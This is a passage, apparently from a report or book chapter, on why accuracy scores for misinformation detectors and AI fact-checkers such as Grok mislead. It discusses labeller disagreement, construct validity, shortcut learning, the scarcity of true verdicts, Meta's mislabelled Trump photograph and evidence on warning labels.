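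### Comparing Grok with three fact-checkers

Some researchers do without a single correct label by comparing how often a detector agrees with fact-checkers to how often the fact-checkers agree with one another. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) did this in *@Grok Is This True?* for two AI assistants that people on X can ask about a post. Grok is X's own assistant, and Perplexity is an AI search company with an account there.

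The researchers have since revised and retitled the paper. The September 2026 version, *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), counts 1,555,275 English-language requests to the two assistants between February and September 2025. The researchers hired three professional fact-checkers, who rated 188 of the posts. Grok-3's verdicts agreed with a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

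The difference of 1.4 points is too small to be meaningful with 188 posts. On this measure, Grok-3 was about as close to a fact-checker as another fact-checker would have been. If all their errors were independent, it would be fair to conclude that Grok-3 was as accurate as the fact-checkers. But a less accurate system could reach the same figure by sharing some of the fact-checkers' mistakes, for instance by relying on the same news reports.

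The fact-checkers also set a low standard here. If each post had one right rating, three people who agreed only 59.3% of the time could have been right at most 80% of the time on average. Some posts may have had no single right rating, because people are most likely to ask about posts that are confusing or contested.

An earlier version of *@Grok Is This True?* compared Perplexity's bot with fact-checkers on 100 posts. The bot's ratings agreed with the fact-checkers' 57.7% of the time, significantly less than the 64.0% agreement among the fact-checkers. It also reports that the two assistants agreed on 52.6% of the posts both had rated and directly contradicted each other, with one answering "true" and the other "false", on 13.6%. They disagreed more mildly on the remaining third.

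Wack and Warren found much higher agreement in a later sample from January and February 2026. A Perplexity model supported 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. They counted only posts on which both Grok and Perplexity reached a definite verdict, which leaves out most milder disagreements. The two systems may also have improved. Neither figure measures accuracy, since two assistants that search the same web can easily make the same mistakes.

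### Is human agreement a ceiling?

Many researchers regard the level of agreement between people as the best score a machine can achieve. This seems natural, because a machine can hardly learn a rule that people apply inconsistently. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) was that agreement between labellers is roughly an upper bound on a classifier's performance. Its classifier did barely better than chance on Albanian and Spanish tweets, but its performance was very close to the level of agreement between the human labellers.

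A detector can match the labels more often than human labellers match each other. Two labellers who are each right 90% of the time would agree on only 82% of claims. A perfect detector would agree with either of them on 90%, because only the labeller's errors would cause disagreement. If the recorded label is the majority answer of three such labellers, the perfect detector would match 97.2% of the labels.

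Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to show that a model can agree with labellers more than they agree with each other. Two simulated labellers marked numbers as positive or negative, and were more likely to mark higher numbers as positive. A simple model learned from 1,000 of their labels and then labelled 100 new numbers. Averaged over 100 runs, its F1 score against the labellers was 0.67, while their score against each other was 0.58. The model scored higher because it always gave the more probable label, while each labeller sometimes gave the less probable one by chance. Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems with scores above human agreement.

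The model could lose this advantage when the labellers used information it lacked. A detector that reads only a post's text may score below human agreement if both labellers can see from the attached image that the post is satire.

These simulations had no correct labels apart from the labellers' own tendencies. The model predicted each labeller better than the other labeller did, which is an achievement but not evidence of better judgement. If both labellers had shared a bias, the model would have learned it and still predicted each one better than the other did.

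*Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) reports on models that classified recordings of brain activity as normal or abnormal. On one dataset, they scored above the usual level of agreement between doctors. The paper explains that a single team had labelled the dataset, so a model could learn to replicate that team's judgement. Doctors elsewhere might disagree with the team, but the score measured only how well the models matched the team's labels.

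Agreement between human labellers is a useful sign of how hard a task is, but it doesn't limit a detector's accuracy score. A detector whose errors are independent of the labellers' can score no higher than the share of labels that are correct, while one that has learned the labellers' mistakes can score up to 100%.

### Scoring a detector against each labeller

When informed people disagree about the answer, a team can ask how many of them would agree with the detector. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) turn this into a score in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* by comparing each output with every labeller's "primary label", the answer that person would give most often if they judged the same item many times without remembering their earlier answers.

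To find these primary labels, they have to separate lasting disagreement from passing mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that someone gives an answer other than their primary label. With two categories, a person who labels the same item twice will contradict themselves when exactly one of the two answers is a slip, which happens with probability:

r = 2p(1 − p)

One of their datasets contains online comments that people labelled toxic or not toxic, and it includes many repeated labels. For comments that just under 60% of people had called toxic, labellers contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so *p* is about 0.176. The share of people whose primary label is "toxic" is then:

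corrected share = (observed share − p) / (1 − 2p)

If six out of ten labellers called a comment toxic, the corrected share is (0.6 − 0.176) / 0.648, or about 65%. It is higher because the labellers' occasional slips had made opinion look more evenly divided than it was. A detector scores 0.65 of a point for calling the comment toxic and 0.35 for calling it harmless, so no detector can score the full point.

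Gordon and colleagues calculated the highest score that any classifier could achieve by always giving the most popular answer. Such a classifier would score 100% by the usual method. Its adjusted accuracy was 62.6% on a set of 50 articles that 26 freelance workers had rated as credible, not credible or uncertain, and 91.1% on a standard image-recognition task, where people mostly agree about what a picture shows.

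They also tested a trained toxicity classifier. After adjustment, its ROC AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.726. This score is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one.

The figure for the articles is less certain than it looks, because no worker had rated the same article twice. Gordon and colleagues used a method from recommender systems to predict each worker's ratings from those of similar workers, and treated the prediction errors as slips by the workers. That gave a *p* of 0.30. If they had counted every rating as a firm opinion, the best possible score would have been 49.1%. The method also works poorly for people whose views are stable but unusual, so it may treat some considered opinions as mistakes.

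The team checked the adjustment on 577 comments for which at least one person had given three or more labels, making that person's primary label fairly clear. The adjustment closed only 27.4% of the gap between the accuracy estimate and the value calculated from those clearer labels.

Ordinary accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, although users consider some worse than others. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, showed 225 people the output of invented classifiers that sorted shoppers' requests by product. Three of the classifiers had the same accuracy, 73%, but participants thought a classifier was more accurate when its mistakes were on items that people also found hard to classify. Even a classifier that matched every label seemed less accurate when the test included ambiguous items.

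An adjusted score measures what share of labellers would accept a detector's decisions. This is useful when the detector judges whether an accurate headline is misleading, provided the labellers resemble the people the detector will affect. It is a poor measure for plain questions of fact. If 60% of labellers wrongly believed that ambulances in Japan normally charge a fee, a detector that correctly rejected the claim would get 0.4 of a point, while one that accepted it would get 0.6.

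## Does matching the labels show that a model detects misinformation?

If every label in a test set is correct, a detector that matches 95% of them is right about 95% of the items, but the score doesn't show how the detector reached its answers. Suppose all the true articles came from the news agency Reuters and all the false ones from other sites. A program that searched each article for the word "Reuters" would get everything right, but it would also flag as false any accurate article that didn't contain the word, such as a local newspaper's own reporting.

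### What construct validity asks for

Psychologists faced this problem much earlier. They can't observe anxiety or intelligence directly, so they infer them from test scores. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, call such an attribute a construct. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores reflect the construct and not something else.

In their example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for a researcher who only wants to predict sweating, but one who says the test measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as academic ambition, since ambitious students would also dread failing. The anxiety interpretation would be more plausible if high scorers also thought less clearly under painful electric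 shocks, and if scores were almost unrelated to career aims.

Anyone who claims that a detector assesses truth also has to rule out other explanations for why its outputs match the labels. The detector might recognise publishers, subjects, dates or writing styles, or it might find the fact-checker's verdict and repeat it.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, apply construct validity to computer systems. Four of the kinds of evidence they describe matter most for misinformation detectors:

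| Evidence | What a team would need to show | A result that would count against the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the concept (content validity) | The test includes every kind of misinformation the detector is supposed to find | A detector of "false or misleading" posts has faced only fabricated stories |
| Agreement with other measures (convergent validity) | The outputs agree with sound judgements that people reached by other methods | The outputs agree only with the fact-checkers who supplied the training labels |
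| Independence from irrelevant features (discriminant validity) | The outputs don't depend on features that have nothing to do with truth | The detector accepts a false article because it imitates a newspaper's house style |
| Prediction (predictive validity) | The outputs predict other things that should go with misinformation | Publishers later correct flagged articles no more often than unflagged ones |

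Jacobs and Wallach distinguish predictive validity from the usual test on held-out data, which shows only that a model can predict more labels of the same kind. Good performance on posts from new sources and later dates is stronger evidence than a held-out score, but it still depends on who labels those posts.

They also warn that agreement with another measure is reassuring only if that measure is valid. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, treats arrests as a record of crimes. Its scores would probably agree with those of other programs that do the same, even though they would all miss crimes that led to no arrest. Two detectors trained on PolitiFact's verdicts could agree for a similar reason.

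Jacobs and Wallach stress that construct validity is always a matter of degree, so a detector that relies partly on irrelevant features isn't worthless. Construct validity also doesn't establish construct legitimacy, which is whether the labellers' concept of misinformation is justified.

Matching fallible human judgements can still be a reasonable start. Cronbach and Meehl point out that people first accepted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold. They came to trust it more than their skin because different observers got the same readings, and because those readings fitted regularities such as the steady melting points of materials. A detector could in principle become more accurate than the fact-checkers it learned from, but showing this would require similar evidence, which scoring it against their labels cannot provide.

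### Words and dates that give away the label

*Shortcut learning* occurs when a model relies on a feature that predicts the labels in its dataset but not in the situations where people will use the model. Thibault and colleagues looked for two such features in their audit of misinformation datasets.

A test for telltale words gave a simple classifier only the 40 most frequent words in each dataset, leaving out very common ones such as "the". The test flagged a dataset if the classifier did much better than random guessing. It flagged six datasets of short claims and six of the nine datasets of longer texts.

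TruthSeeker2023 is a large collection of tweets. Nearly all its tweets that mention politicians are labeled "false", and only the labels on those containing "Trump" vary much. Tweets with the words "vaccines" or "Pfizer" are consistently labeled false, while those with "marijuana" or "wealth" are always labeled true. Even if all these labels are correct, a classifier could learn from them that anything about Pfizer is false.

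Dates can have the same effect when researchers collect true and false items at different times. A tweet's identification number partly encodes when it was posted. A classifier that used only the first three digits of that number, and none of the tweet's text, achieved an F1 score above 80% on Twitter15 and Twitter16, two older rumour datasets. GPT-4, which read the tweets but had no training on these datasets, scored between 49% and 67%, so someone comparing only the scores would choose the classifier.

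Many claims also lack the information a detector would need to judge them. Eight experts examined 1,230 claims from 29 datasets, and each concluded that at least half could not be assessed without looking for evidence. Some can't be assessed even with a search engine, such as "The senator said the earth is flat", which doesn't identify the senator. A classifier that reads only the text and still does well on such claims must be relying on something else, such as remembered facts or clues in the wording.

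The audit is more encouraging about language models that search the web. Thibault and colleagues had two experts read GPT-4's explanations in 100 cases where its answer matched the label in LIAR-New. The experts agreed that the reasoning was valid in 76 cases and invalid in one. On a set of COVID-19 claims, the figures were 89 and zero. This is some evidence that GPT-4 was usually right for good reasons, although a model's written explanation may not describe how it reached its answer.

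### Unfamiliar publishers and events

Testing a model on articles that differ from its training data in one known respect can also expose shortcuts. Verhoeven and colleagues built the misinfo-general dataset for this purpose, with 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers, published between 2017 and 2022. Each article's label is based on its publisher's Media Bias/Fact Check rating. To make shortcuts harder for a model to learn, the team removed duplicates and masked passages in which publishers named themselves.

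They then trained a modest-sized language model several times, each time holding out a different kind of article for testing. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random guesses and 1 for perfect classification.

| What was unfamiliar in the test | Score on familiar kinds of article | Score on unfamiliar articles |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a random split) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
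| The COVID-19 pandemic | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |

The model performed as well as ever on articles about the pandemic, although it had no means of checking their facts. The news articles in its original training ended in February 2019, and the team kept articles about COVID-19 out of the rest of its training, so it can have had almost no information about the virus. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that this was because established publishers wrote about the pandemic much as they had written about everything else.

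The model performed worst on publishers whose political leaning was missing from its training data. If a platform trained a detector mainly on left-leaning and centrist outlets, the detector could get a high test score and still misclassify a large share of right-leaning ones.

On misinfo-general, training the model on only the most prolific publisher in each rating category widened the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar publishers from about 0.1 to about 0.5. Many datasets draw their true articles from a few outlets, so their test scores probably overstate performance on other outlets by more than misinfo-general's do.

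But recognising publishers can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of model scored only 0.18 when the team trained it to name an article's publisher. The detector must have learned something that many unreliable sites have in common, such as a way of writing.

Larger models can recognise sources in a different way. A DeepSeek reasoning model scored 0.52 on a smaller sample, compared with 0.41 for the specially trained model. The DeepSeek model's written reasoning often mentioned publishers and people quoted in the article whose reliability it already had information about.

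A source's reputation is real evidence about its articles, and a sensible reader also trusts Reuters more than an unknown website. But relying on reputation gives the wrong answer when a respected newspaper makes a mistake or an obscure site gets a story right. A reader who already knows the source's reputation would most need a detector in those cases.

### Three replications

*SoK* (Xiao and Mayer, 2023) surveyed 248 papers on misinformation detection. About 70% of those that reported performance gave an accuracy above 80% on at least one task. But all the methods for judging whole articles looked for indirect signs of misinformation, such as emotional language, instead of checking the articles' claims.

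Few teams had tested their detectors on new material as it appeared online. Two teams that tested detectors of unreliable websites this way both reported large drops in performance. One had trained its detector on a list in which all the real news sites were still active but only 34% of the misinformation sites were, so the detector may have learned partly to recognise abandoned websites.

Xiao and Mayer also obtained the code and data for three detectors and examined them more closely.

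One method for classifying news articles was 99.5% accurate on ISOT, a dataset of 45,000 articles. All of ISOT's true articles came from Reuters, and Thibault and colleagues found that common words and dates also predict many of its labels. On 804 stories about the Syrian war, the same method was 52.1% accurate, slightly less than if it had labeled every story true.

To test whether the classifier responded to facts, Xiao and Mayer collected 100 recent articles from Reuters and 100 from the *New York Times*. They falsified half of each set by changing names, reversing verbs and altering statistics, while keeping the style. The classifier's accuracy was about 50% on both sets, so it could not distinguish genuine reports from falsified ones.

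The classifier rejected every genuine Reuters article in the half-altered set and accepted most of the *New York Times* articles, true or false. Xiao and Mayer attribute these errors to the newspapers' house styles. In the simplest version of that explanation, the classifier learned to treat Reuters' style as a sign of truth, but then it should have accepted the Reuters articles. The classifier clearly failed to detect altered facts, but it is less certain why.

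The second detector looks for troll accounts on Reddit using six counts of how often an account interacts with known trolls. Only one count, the number of comments on posts where trolls had also commented, consistently predicted the labels with more than 60% accuracy. The detector therefore finds accounts that comment in the same discussions as known trolls, and its developers acknowledge that it can't detect new kinds of trolling.

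The third detector rates whole websites using several kinds of information, including how each site is hosted. Xiao and Mayer found that its performance depended mostly on the text of the articles, so it had much the same weaknesses as an article classifier.

These results concern trained classifiers, and the survey leaves a fuller study of language models to later work. A current model with web search would probably detect many of the altered facts in the newspaper articles, but it might also find the answer online without assessing anything.

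### When the model can look up the verdict

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues tested 15 language models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked. The models had to match PolitiFact's rating on its six-point scale or answer that they did not have enough information.

In Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, standard models working without help had macro F1 scores of roughly 0.1 to 0.3, and models designed to reason at length did little better. The researchers then gave each model short summaries of PolitiFact's own articles that a search program had picked as most similar to the claim. The best score was 0.90, up from 0.27 without the summaries.

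DeVerna and colleagues conclude that language models are limited mainly by whether they have the right information, not by how they reason about it. They recommend that developers build curated collections of evidence for models to consult.

The results could equally mean only that models can reproduce PolitiFact's ratings when given those ratings. When the search program selected six summaries, they included the one about the claim being checked 98% of the time. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets. A model could therefore get nearly every answer right by finding the matching summary and copying the rating, which requires no knowledge of politics.

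The researchers openly describe the task as reproducing the labels that professional fact-checkers assign. This ability is useful. If someone asks a chatbot about a rumour that PolitiFact has already investigated, an accurate report of what PolitiFact found would help them. The task was not trivial for every model, since the smallest model's score rose by only 0.26.

But the experiment can't show that models would judge a new claim correctly if they had good evidence. To test that, researchers would have to give models documents and data that don't contain anyone's verdict, preferably about claims nobody had checked yet. Usmanova and colleagues came closer by supplying evidence that labellers had marked as relevant. The gain they found supports the view that access to evidence matters, though the two experiments' claims and scoring differed too much for a direct comparison.

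The same doubt applies to models that search the web for themselves. Searching raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but 46% of its answers linked to the PolitiFact article that contained the verdict.

The low scores without help are also hard to interpret. A model that answered "false" when PolitiFact had chosen "pants on fire" was counted as wrong, although professional fact-checkers often differ by one step too. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may have far more knowledge. But a newer model is more likely to have been trained on PolitiFact's articles, so a higher score wouldn't necessarily mean it was better at assessing claims.

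### Why true claims are scarce

Many of these shortcuts exist because fact-checkers rarely publish a verdict of "true". Wack and Warren calculated that 8% of the verdicts that Altuncu and colleagues collected were "true", or 11% including "mostly true". Among the 26 organisations with at least 500 checks, the median share of "true" verdicts was 1.1%. The overall share fell from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024.

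This doesn't mean that most of what people say is false. Fact-checkers choose claims that they can check, that are spreading and that seem important, and they have little reason to confirm something nobody doubts. Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions, is an exception, with 73.7% of its verdicts classified as true.

Wack and Warren also studied what social media users want checked. They collected posts on X that users had asked Grok about in January and February 2026. Grok rated 19,042 of the posts either true or false, and 51.4% of these were rated true. When mixed answers and refusals are included, the shares are 40.0% true and 37.9% false.

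Grok's verdicts can be wrong, and people who question a post in public may not have typical doubts. Still, Grok's errors are unlikely to explain the difference between 8% and 51%. If only 8% of the posts had been true and Grok had misjudged a fifth of both the true and the false ones, it would have rated about 25% of them true, not 51%. Fact-checkers' verdicts are therefore a poor guide to the mix of claims people wonder about, let alone everything they read.

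Verhoeven and colleagues explain that many dataset builders take their true texts from a few mainstream publishers because true verdicts are scarce. The true and false texts then differ in style, subject and date as well as truth. Some builders avoid this by altering true texts to make false ones. Both sets then cover the same subjects, but a classifier may learn to distinguish the original writers' habits from those of the people who altered the texts.

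The mixture also affects how often a detector's flags are correct. A hypothetical detector might flag 90% of false claims and 10% of true ones. In a test set where 92% of the claims are false, 99% of its flags would be correct. If half the claims were false, as in Grok's verdicts, 90% would be correct. On a feed where 5% of the claims are false, only 32% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

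### Detectors that rank posts for people to check

Developers can reply that a detector doesn't have to assess truth to be useful. Cronbach and Meehl accept a similar argument about job tests. An employer who doesn't care whether workers can manipulate blocks can still use a test with blocks if the scores predict something that matters to the job. Similarly, a platform could use a detector that recognises dubious websites to decide which posts its staff should look at first. Xiao and Mayer describe a small group of tools that already have this more modest aim and show human fact-checkers which claims are worth checking.

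This is a good reply, and it requires a different kind of evidence. Suppose a platform's staff can check 100 posts a day out of 10,000, and 200 of the 10,000 contain misinformation. If they chose posts at random, they would find about two of the 200. If 30 of the detector's top 100 contained misinformation, they would find 15 times as many by checking those, even though the detector was wrong about the other 70. The platform should also compare the detector with its other options. If 40 of every 100 posts reported by users contained misinformation, the detector would be worth having only if it found misinformation that users had not reported.

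The team has to measure this on the platform's current posts, because a detector that relies on style or subject may stop working when the news changes or when people learn to avoid its cues. The staff should judge each post without seeing the detector's score, which might influence them. They also need to check a random sample of posts that the detector ranked low. Otherwise, they might never see a false story from a respected newspaper that the detector had missed. Separate results for left-leaning and right-leaning sources would reveal the kind of weakness that Verhoeven and colleagues found.

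A ranking can also predict its target well and still be harmful if the target is wrong. Jacobs and Wallach discuss programs that choose patients for extra medical care by predicting their treatment costs. Black patients in the United States often have less access to care, so their past costs were lower than those of white patients with similar needs. In one such program, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. More accurate cost predictions would not have fixed this, because cost was the wrong measure of need. A detector trained to predict which posts fact-checkers will call false could similarly miss accurate but misleading headlines, such as the one about the doctor who died after a vaccination.

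Evidence that a ranking helps staff doesn't justify acting on it without human review. If the platform in the example deleted the detector's top 100 posts without checking them, 70 of the deletions would be mistakes.

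## What is lost when a detector is called accurate, and what could be reported instead?

A platform choosing between deleting posts and sending them to staff for review needs to know more than a detector's overall score. The statement "this detector is 90% accurate" leaves out who supplied the labels, what evidence they used and when, how often they disagreed, how many unclear items were dropped, and whom the mistakes hurt. Somebody usually had most of this information, but it was lost when people reduced written fact-checks to one-word labels and then reduced thousands of labels to a percentage.

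### From a written verdict to a percentage

For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten professional fact-checkers from five continents in June and July 2024 about how they reach and explain their verdicts. Finding evidence was the core of the job. The fact-checkers looked for primary sources such as court documents, official statistics and original footage. A Ukrainian journalist avoided citing news articles because "media will provide interpretation". The fact-checkers also compared sources, checked whether the data covered the right period, and telephoned experts when the documents were not enough. At one Polish organisation, the whole team has to agree before it publishes an article.

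All ten fact-checkers wanted readers to be able to repeat the check. One described telling readers which website to open and which page of a document to look for. But even a careful article leaves things out, because the fact-checkers tidy up a messy investigation so that readers can follow it.

Much more is lost when a fact-checker picks a rating. The director of a Polish organisation said that labels such as "false" are easy to understand but "make reality much simpler than it is". Full Fact in Britain and Pagella Politica in Italy publish verdicts of a sentence or more, so they can specify which part of a claim is wrong. The Polish director preferred this approach but worried that longer verdicts leave more room for emotive wording. Several interviewees suspected that some readers remember only "true" or "false" whatever the fact-checker writes.

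Three of the fact-checkers interviewed had abandoned claims that lacked enough evidence, while others publish such claims as unverifiable because it is useful to know that a popular story has no good data behind it. A dataset built from published verdicts omits the abandoned claims, so the claims it contains look easier to judge than the full set the fact-checkers worked on.

Ten people's accounts of their own work, which may show it at its best, can't establish how common these practices are. But a dataset that stores only a claim and a category omits most of the information they care about. Combining several labellers' answers then removes their disagreements, and averaging over the test set counts a harmless mistake the same as a serious one.

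### Who bears the errors

*Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2022) distinguishes the people who post a claim, the people who read it and the people it is about. When a detector wrongly flags an accurate post, the person who posted it loses credibility or an audience, and readers may lose access to legitimate information. When it misses a false post, readers may believe it and the people it describes may suffer. In one case that Neumann and colleagues cite, rumours on WhatsApp convinced local people that the victims were dangerous, and a mob murdered them.

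A single accuracy score can hide a large difference between groups, as in this invented test:

| Language of the post | Posts | Errors | Accuracy against labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 800 | 40 | 95% |
| Tagalog | 200 | 60 | 70% |
| **All** | 1,000 | 100 | 90% |

If most of the 60 errors are false alarms, the detector mainly harms people who write in Tagalog. If most are misses, it gives Tagalog readers, and anyone the false posts accuse, less protection than English speakers get. The table would be the same in both cases, even though the platform would need a different remedy for each.

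Gaps like this are plausible because fact-checkers are unevenly spread. By the count Neumann and colleagues use, North America has about 136 fact-checking organisations per billion people and Asia has about 19, so developers have far fewer labels and less evidence for claims that matter in Asia. Neumann and colleagues present a framework but no measured error rates, so their paper isn't evidence that any particular detector treats a group unfairly. Under their framework, a team would measure the rates of false alarms and misses for each group of speakers, readers and subjects. This can be difficult when a platform doesn't know who belongs to which group. Guessing can also do harm, for example when software infers the gender of transgender people.

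Reducing one group's burden can also increase another's. Facebook reportedly relaxed its standards for some conservative sources after complaints of bias. Neumann and colleagues point out that this exposed conservative readers to more misinformation.

### A correct label on the wrong photograph

On 13 July 2024 a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania. Evan Vucci of the Associated Press photographed Trump raising his fist as Secret Service agents moved him off the stage. By the next day people were sharing a doctored copy that showed two of the agents smiling, as evidence that the attack was staged.

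Facebook correctly labelled the doctored copy as altered, but it put the same label on some copies of the genuine photograph. Under Vucci's picture, users read that fact-checkers had "reviewed a similar photo and said it was altered", according to the business magazine Entrepreneur. PetaPixel's *Facebook Mistook a Real Trump Assassination Photo As Fake* (2024) reports that Meta publicly admitted the error on 29 July. USA Today had published a fact-check of the doctored version two weeks earlier.

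Kaplan (2024), a Meta vice-president, explained the error in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses*. When fact-checkers rate an item, Meta's software also labels content that is the same or almost the same. The two photographs differed only slightly, so the software gave the real one the fake one's label.

The fact-checkers were right, and the error arose when the software copied their conclusion to another picture without their reasons. *Posts Use Altered Image of Secret Service Agents Following Trump Shooting* (FactCheck.org, 2024) explains that the agents' expressions were altered and that they look concerned in Vucci's original, which AP published on 14 July. Anyone shown those details beside the flagged picture could have seen that nobody in it was smiling and that the verdict didn't apply. Meta could also have stored the original next to the fake and set its software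 not to label anything that matched the original more closely than the fake.

A team that measured only whether fact-checkers' labels were correct would have counted this case as a success. To find the weakness, the team would have had to test the software on pairs of nearly identical items that deserve different labels.

A 2021 dispute shows how a label that was already contested can lose information. The medical journal *The BMJ* had reported a whistleblower's concerns about data from Ventavia, a contractor in Pfizer's vaccine trial. Lead Stories, a fact-checking company that worked with Facebook, rated the article "missing context". The journal replied that its article contained no outright errors. Miller (2021), in *Lead Stories' Response To BMJ Open Letter*, answered that the headline oversold the whistleblower and that anti-vaccine activists were using the article as "proof" of fraud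 throughout the trial.

People can reasonably disagree about how much context a headline needs, but the company's editor told The BMJ that the "missing context" label was for content that was "otherwise true or real". *Viral Suppression* recounts that Facebook showed this rating to people who tried to share the article, but told administrators of groups where members had shared it that their groups had "partly false information". A dataset builder who merges "missing context" with "false" likewise labels every article with that rating as false.

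### The case for simple labels and scores

Platforms handle far more posts than anyone could write about. Facebook reportedly labelled 180 million messages as potentially misleading during the 2020 US election season. Speed matters too, because a false rumour about a shooting can do its damage within hours. A quick warning that is usually right may prevent more harm than a careful paragraph a week later.

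Fact-checkers made a similar argument when Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its US fact-checking programme. The International Fact-Checking Network's *An open letter to Mark Zuckerberg from the world's fact-checkers* (2025) credited the programme with helping to protect millions of users from hoaxes. The signatories had a stake in the programme, but anyone who objects to imperfect labels should also consider what happens to people accused in unlabelled rumours.

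Single scores are useful for comparison. A developer who changes a prompt needs to know whether the detector got better or worse, and a platform considering ten detectors can't easily compare written evaluations of each.

These are good reasons to use short labels and headline scores, but they don't justify discarding the details. Facebook can attach one explanation to a million copies of the same photograph, and a developer can publish a percentage with a fuller account of how the team obtained it.

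### How people respond to automated labels

The available experiments suggest that automated warnings have modest effects on readers and that extra information can backfire, so the wording matters.

Lim and Perrault (2024), in *Effects of Automated Misinformation Warning Labels*, showed political posts to 200 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, and told them that a computer program had checked the posts. In the first part, each person saw four false posts, two of which carried the warning "This post may be false", and chose whether to like, comment on or share each one. The warning reduced the share of posts that people wanted to comment on from 25% to 20%, but had no significant effect on likes.

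Lim and Perrault's abstract also reports that warnings reduced sharing, but the evidence for that is weak. People chose to share 3.8% of the unlabelled posts and 2.5% of the labelled ones, or about 15 and 10 out of 400, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.077).

In the second part, the program gave a reason for each warning:

| Reason given | Posts people wanted to share |
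|---|---|
| None (from the first part) | 2.5% |
| Users had reported many similar posts as false | 4.3% |
| Users had reported many of the account's other posts as false | 4.5% |
| The post was spreading widely and very quickly | 7.5% |

People were significantly more willing to share posts with the warning about rapid spread than posts with any other warning. They may have taken it as a sign that the post was popular. The comparison with the unexplained warning is less certain, because participants always saw that one first and might have become more willing to share as the experiment went on. The study measured intentions to share in a mock feed. It analysed only false posts, so it can't show how people respond to a mistaken warning on an accurate post.

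Other experiments have had mixed results. In one that Lim and Perrault describe, a warning attributed to machine learning was less effective than one from human fact-checkers, but participants who also saw a graph of the factors behind the program's decision were better than any other group at telling real news from fake. Warren and colleagues, however, cite a study in which explanations did not change how believable people found a story and made them more likely to follow the system when it was wrong. An explanation can therefore make a bad label more persuasive. It helps most if it gives readers something they can check, such as the original photograph.

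### Naming the source and the date

A label could take the form "contradicted by source S as of date D". For the doctored photograph, it might be "altered: compare the AP original, published 14 July 2024". Someone who distrusts the source can then see what the label depends on. If the source later issues a correction, a team can find every label that cites it and recheck those claims. Dates would also have shown developers that many labels on the laboratory-origin claim were older than the evidence they were using in 2021.

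Fact-checkers already gather this information, so keeping it for new labels costs little. Recovering it for an old dataset would be expensive because someone would have to reread the articles. Checking claims from scratch for Niwa and colleagues' Japanese dataset, which has dated labels and approved sources, cost about $7.50 per claim.

This format suits claims that a document can contradict. It is less suitable for a misleading headline, because each word may be consistent with every source. The named source can also be wrong. An experiment that used vague reasons such as "similar posts" does not show how readers would respond to a named source and date.

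### Recording the spread of answers

*AMBIFC* (Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues, 2024) presents a fact-checking dataset that keeps labellers' disagreements. Crowd workers rewrote yes-or-no questions typed into a search engine as statements. Other workers read passages from a relevant Wikipedia page and decided whether each one supported the claim, refuted it or did neither. Two people judged every passage, and three more joined if either of the first two had found support or refutation.

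One claim was "You cannot have a skunk as a pet", and the passage explained that people in Britain can legally keep skunks without a licence. Five of the seven labellers answered "refuted", one "supported" and one "neutral". The claim doesn't mention a country, so more than one of these answers is defensible. A majority vote would record only "refuted", whereas a soft label records the share of labellers who gave each answer, which here is 71% refuted, 14% supported and 14% neutral.

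The team scored models by how closely their probabilities matched the labellers' answers:

score = 1 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the model's share and the labellers' share for each answer)

A model that gave "refuted" a probability of 100% would score 0.71 on the skunk claim. Over the whole test set, a model trained on single labels averaged 0.765, and one trained on soft labels averaged 0.826. The researchers achieved part of that gain without retraining, by making the single-label model less confident, which raised its score to 0.783.

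Glockner and colleagues conclude that disagreement in their data reflects ambiguity rather than noise. They examined 384 items for features such as vague words and missing details. Together with other features such as length and negation, these accounted for 37% of the variation in agreement, which is substantial but leaves most of it unexplained. Lasting differences between labellers could be the main cause of the rest. Carelessness probably isn't, since the team found errors in only about 3% of the work it reviewed.

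Soft labels need several people per item, which multiplies the cost. Both soft labels and scores against individual labellers suit questions of judgement better than questions of fact. Percentages also need explaining. One fact-checker asked Warren and colleagues, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another said that a bare confidence score would make him more sceptical, though he would welcome the reason for the doubt.

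### More than one score, and the option not to answer

A team that has kept its labellers' individual answers can score a detector against them as well as against the combined label, with almost no extra work. AmbiFC shows how much the scores can differ. Its combined labels come from Dawid and Skene's method. Its labellers could mark a passage as unclear, and the table separates the passages that at least one labeller marked this way from those that none did.

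| | Nobody marked it unclear | Somebody marked it unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of claim and passage | 24,689 | 26,680 |
| Agreement between labellers (alpha), where five or more answered | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Individual answers that match the combined label | 93.4% | 66.9% |
| Model's match with the combined label | 94.1% | 68.8% |
| Model's match with individual answers | 87.3% | 57.1% |

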